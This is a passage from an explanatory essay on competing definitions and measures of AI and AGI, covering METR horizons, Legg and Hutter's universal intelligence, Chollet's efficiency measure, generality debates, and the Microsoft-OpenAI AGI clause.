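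The same question arises when companies report their own progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. To interpret that rise, a reader needs to know whether the estimates assume a person working with or without AI. By October, OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If the estimates assumed that much help, some tasks that once took six hours would now fall into the two-to-four-hour group, making that group harder on average.

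METR has also tried comparing costs instead of times. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more. In a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain, and six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The metric puts human labor, AI and computing power on one scale, but like any standard based on cost, it changes with wages and prices.

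### Universal intelligence

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition that doesn't mention people. They wanted to capture an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all environments *μ*.

Here *π* is the agent, which is anything that chooses actions. An environment *μ*, such as a game, responds to those actions with observations and rewards, and must be something a computer could simulate. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count more. Legg and Hutter based this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations.

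Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game with a complexity of 2 bits and a maze with a complexity of 5 bits. (Real environments would need far longer programs.) The game's weight is 2⁻², or 1/4, and the maze's is 2⁻⁵, or 1/32.

| | Reward in game | Reward in maze | Score, game simpler | Score, maze simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.181 | 0.269 |
| Agent B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.203 | 0.050 |

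Agent B gets the higher score in the first case, 0.8/4 + 0.1/32 = 0.203, even though it does very badly in the maze, because the maze has a weight of only 1/32.

The last column shows the result of swapping the complexities. They can swap because a program's length depends on its language, or more exactly on the *reference machine* that runs it. A language with a built-in command for mazes makes the maze simple. Any two general-purpose languages give complexities that differ by at most some constant, since a program in one can begin with a translator for the other. But a 100-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed that the choice of reference machine makes the measure entirely subjective.

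Nobody can calculate the score exactly either. Researchers can find short programs, but to prove that one is the shortest, they would have to rule out every shorter program. They can't always do this, because some of those programs may run for a very long time, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop.

Researchers can approximate the measure by testing agents on a random sample of simple environments. In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave such a test to people and a basic learning program, and the two got similar scores. Only the people could also hold a conversation, so the test evidently missed most of what people mean by intelligence. Even if people are wrong about intelligence, it is hard to see why what the test measures should be called by the same word.

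### Learning efficiency and ability scales

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, objected in 2019 that a high score shows skill, which developers can buy with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Much simplified, a system's score on a task it has learned is

*generalization difficulty* / (*priors* + *experience*),

averaged over a range of tasks and weighted by how much each one matters. Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already seen. Priors are what the system knew before it began, and experience is the information it received while learning. Take two systems that both master a new game with a difficulty of 6, in invented units. One starts with 1 unit of priors and uses 2 of experience, so it scores 2. The other also starts with 1 but uses 29, so it scores 0.2, even if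 they now play equally well.

Chollet's definition can rank a beginner above a champion, and nobody's score changes because other people improve. But a fair comparison with people requires the machine to start with similar knowledge. Chollet therefore designed the ARC puzzles to need only what he takes to be people's basic knowledge: that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and simple ideas of number and geometry. He described his notion of generality as general "in a limited sense" because it takes human cognition as its frame of reference. ARC-AGI-3 scores also measure efficiency against a human baseline, so in practice people set that standard.

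Hernández-Orallo has worked on measuring abilities by what tasks demand instead of who passes them. Suppose a machine solves 99% of problems that need one step of reasoning, 90% of those that need two, 50% of those that need three and 10% of those that need four. We can put its ability at three steps, where it succeeds half the time. METR's curve works the same way, but measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans.

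In 2025 Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and others developed 18 such scales for demands including reasoning, attention and different kinds of knowledge. A language model rated each question using written descriptions of the levels. Researchers can compare a system's abilities with the demands of a new question to predict whether the system will answer it correctly. This method is more useful than a single total score and doesn't require any person to take the test.

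People still wrote the descriptions and decided which demands to include. Romero and colleagues want to tie the levels of such scales to the world's population. If each level is ten times as demanding as the one before, about 1 person in 1,000 can do a level-3 task. This would make the numbers easier to understand, but it would measure tasks against people again, and the scale would need a date because the world's population changes.

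### Is human intelligence general?

Some researchers think that people were the wrong model for *general* intelligence from the start. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. By this definition, people are not general, because computers can learn tasks that people apparently can't, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing.

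Yampolskiy quotes an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts the roughly one million nerve fibers running from each eye to the brain and inserts a device that permanently scrambles their order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is sure that the brain would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation were done in infancy, because its wiring depends on neighboring fibers carrying neighboring parts of the image. Many image-recognition programs depend on the same arrangement and would also perform worse. A program that didn't depend on it could handle the scrambling, but would need more examples when learning from ordinary images. Being specialized for the world as it is therefore helps people learn quickly.

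This is a good reason not to treat "human-level" and "general" as synonyms. But Yampolskiy's definition is so demanding that perhaps nothing could satisfy it, and he accepts that it makes AGI the same as superintelligence. He concludes "from definitions" that AI will reach superintelligence abruptly. That can't be right, because how fast machines improve doesn't depend on what anyone calls them.

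Generality across all possible tasks may not make sense. Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorems, by which every method does equally well on average if all conceivable problems count the same. A method can therefore do better than others only on some selection of problems. This is why Majumdar treats generality as relative to a distribution of tasks.

Majumdar adds that a small change in the distribution of tasks can reverse the verdict. Suppose an AGI must succeed at 95% of tasks, and a machine fails at one kind of task but succeeds at all others. The machine passes with 96% if that kind makes up 4% of tasks, but fails with 94% if it makes up 6%. This matters less for machines that aren't close to the threshold, since a two-point shift can't make a machine with a 99% success rate fail. Majumdar also proves that no computer program could correctly decide for every possible system whether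 it is an AGI. Researchers can still test a particular system on a large sample of tasks and report how confident they are in the result.

Krakauer instead defines generality as psychologists do when they study people, by how much scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together. He calculated that a single factor could account for 90% of the variation in 19 language models' scores on five tests, compared with 40–60% for people. On a set of four tests, the share was 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 and 64% for those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length arrived. By this measure, AI became less general while becoming more capable. However, the later figure comes from only four models, and the measure describes a group of models, so it can't show whether any one of them is generally intelligent.

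All these definitions require someone to choose the tasks or their weights. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) criticizes universal intelligence for presenting such choices as purely technical. Legg and Hutter's formula gives an environment that rewards cheating the same weight as an equally simple one that rewards honesty, and ignoring that difference is also a decision about what to value.

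Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, considers existing definitions too human-centered and proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. But his first criterion for a good definition is that it should resemble what people already mean by the word. He points out that nobody would accept a 100-meter running time as a measure of intelligence, however precise it was. The criterion is reasonable, and it means that people still judge which definitions are acceptable, even when the definition itself doesn't mention them.

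### Defining AI by its effects, or dropping the goal

Another approach defines AI by its effect on the world, rather than by its internal workings or test results. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defined *transformative AI* as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some forecasters make this more precise by asking when the world economy will grow by 30% a year. At that rate it would double in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

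This standard is fairly stable, because the industrial revolution is over and its size won't change much. It also concerns what most people care about. But no one can use it to confirm that AI is transformative until the transformation has begun, which is too late for a warning. The standard also doesn't measure ability. The steam engine had effects on this scale without being intelligent, and many simple machines in the right places might also transform a great deal, while a brilliant machine kept in a laboratory transforms nothing.

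Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather the field stop using AGI as its main goal. They argue that the term creates an illusion of agreement, makes vague claims harder to refute, and lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for. They want multiple specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. If the field needs something to unite it, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

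That is good advice for someone planning research. A team building a system to detect tumors can measure whether it detects them, and gains nothing by calling the result a step toward AGI. The advice is less helpful to people who want to know whether machines in general are about to match them, because a list of separate goals doesn't answer that question.

### Who decides?

Microsoft and OpenAI needed a workable definition of AGI because their partnership gave Microsoft rights that would end or change once OpenAI achieved it. The definition in OpenAI's Charter was too vague to settle when that happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report by The Information that their 2023 agreement used a financial test. OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were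 entitled, about $100 billion. This test defines AGI by its effects and is fairly precise, but it has little to do with intelligence, since the oil company Saudi Aramco earned more than $100 billion in 2022 alone.

According to Microsoft (2025), a new agreement in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it, so an independent panel made sense. But Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the experts would know whether AGI had been reached. The panel's independence removes a conflict of interest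 but doesn't settle which people, tasks or tools it should use.

Microsoft and OpenAI soon made the question less important. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead. When Greg Brockman said four months later that he thought AGI had arrived, the payments no longer depended on whether he was right, because the agreement now used a date, which is much easier to verify than AGI.

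Governments can also change the meaning of a term by decree. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, cites the growing abilities of the most advanced systems as the reason for the change. But according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, it gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system, advanced or not, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

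A spam filter meets that definition, though it is nowhere near a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The legal definition doesn't compare machines with people, so it doesn't shift as human abilities change, but it can't distinguish a weak system from a strong one. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new federal definition for Congress to consider, so the current one may not last.
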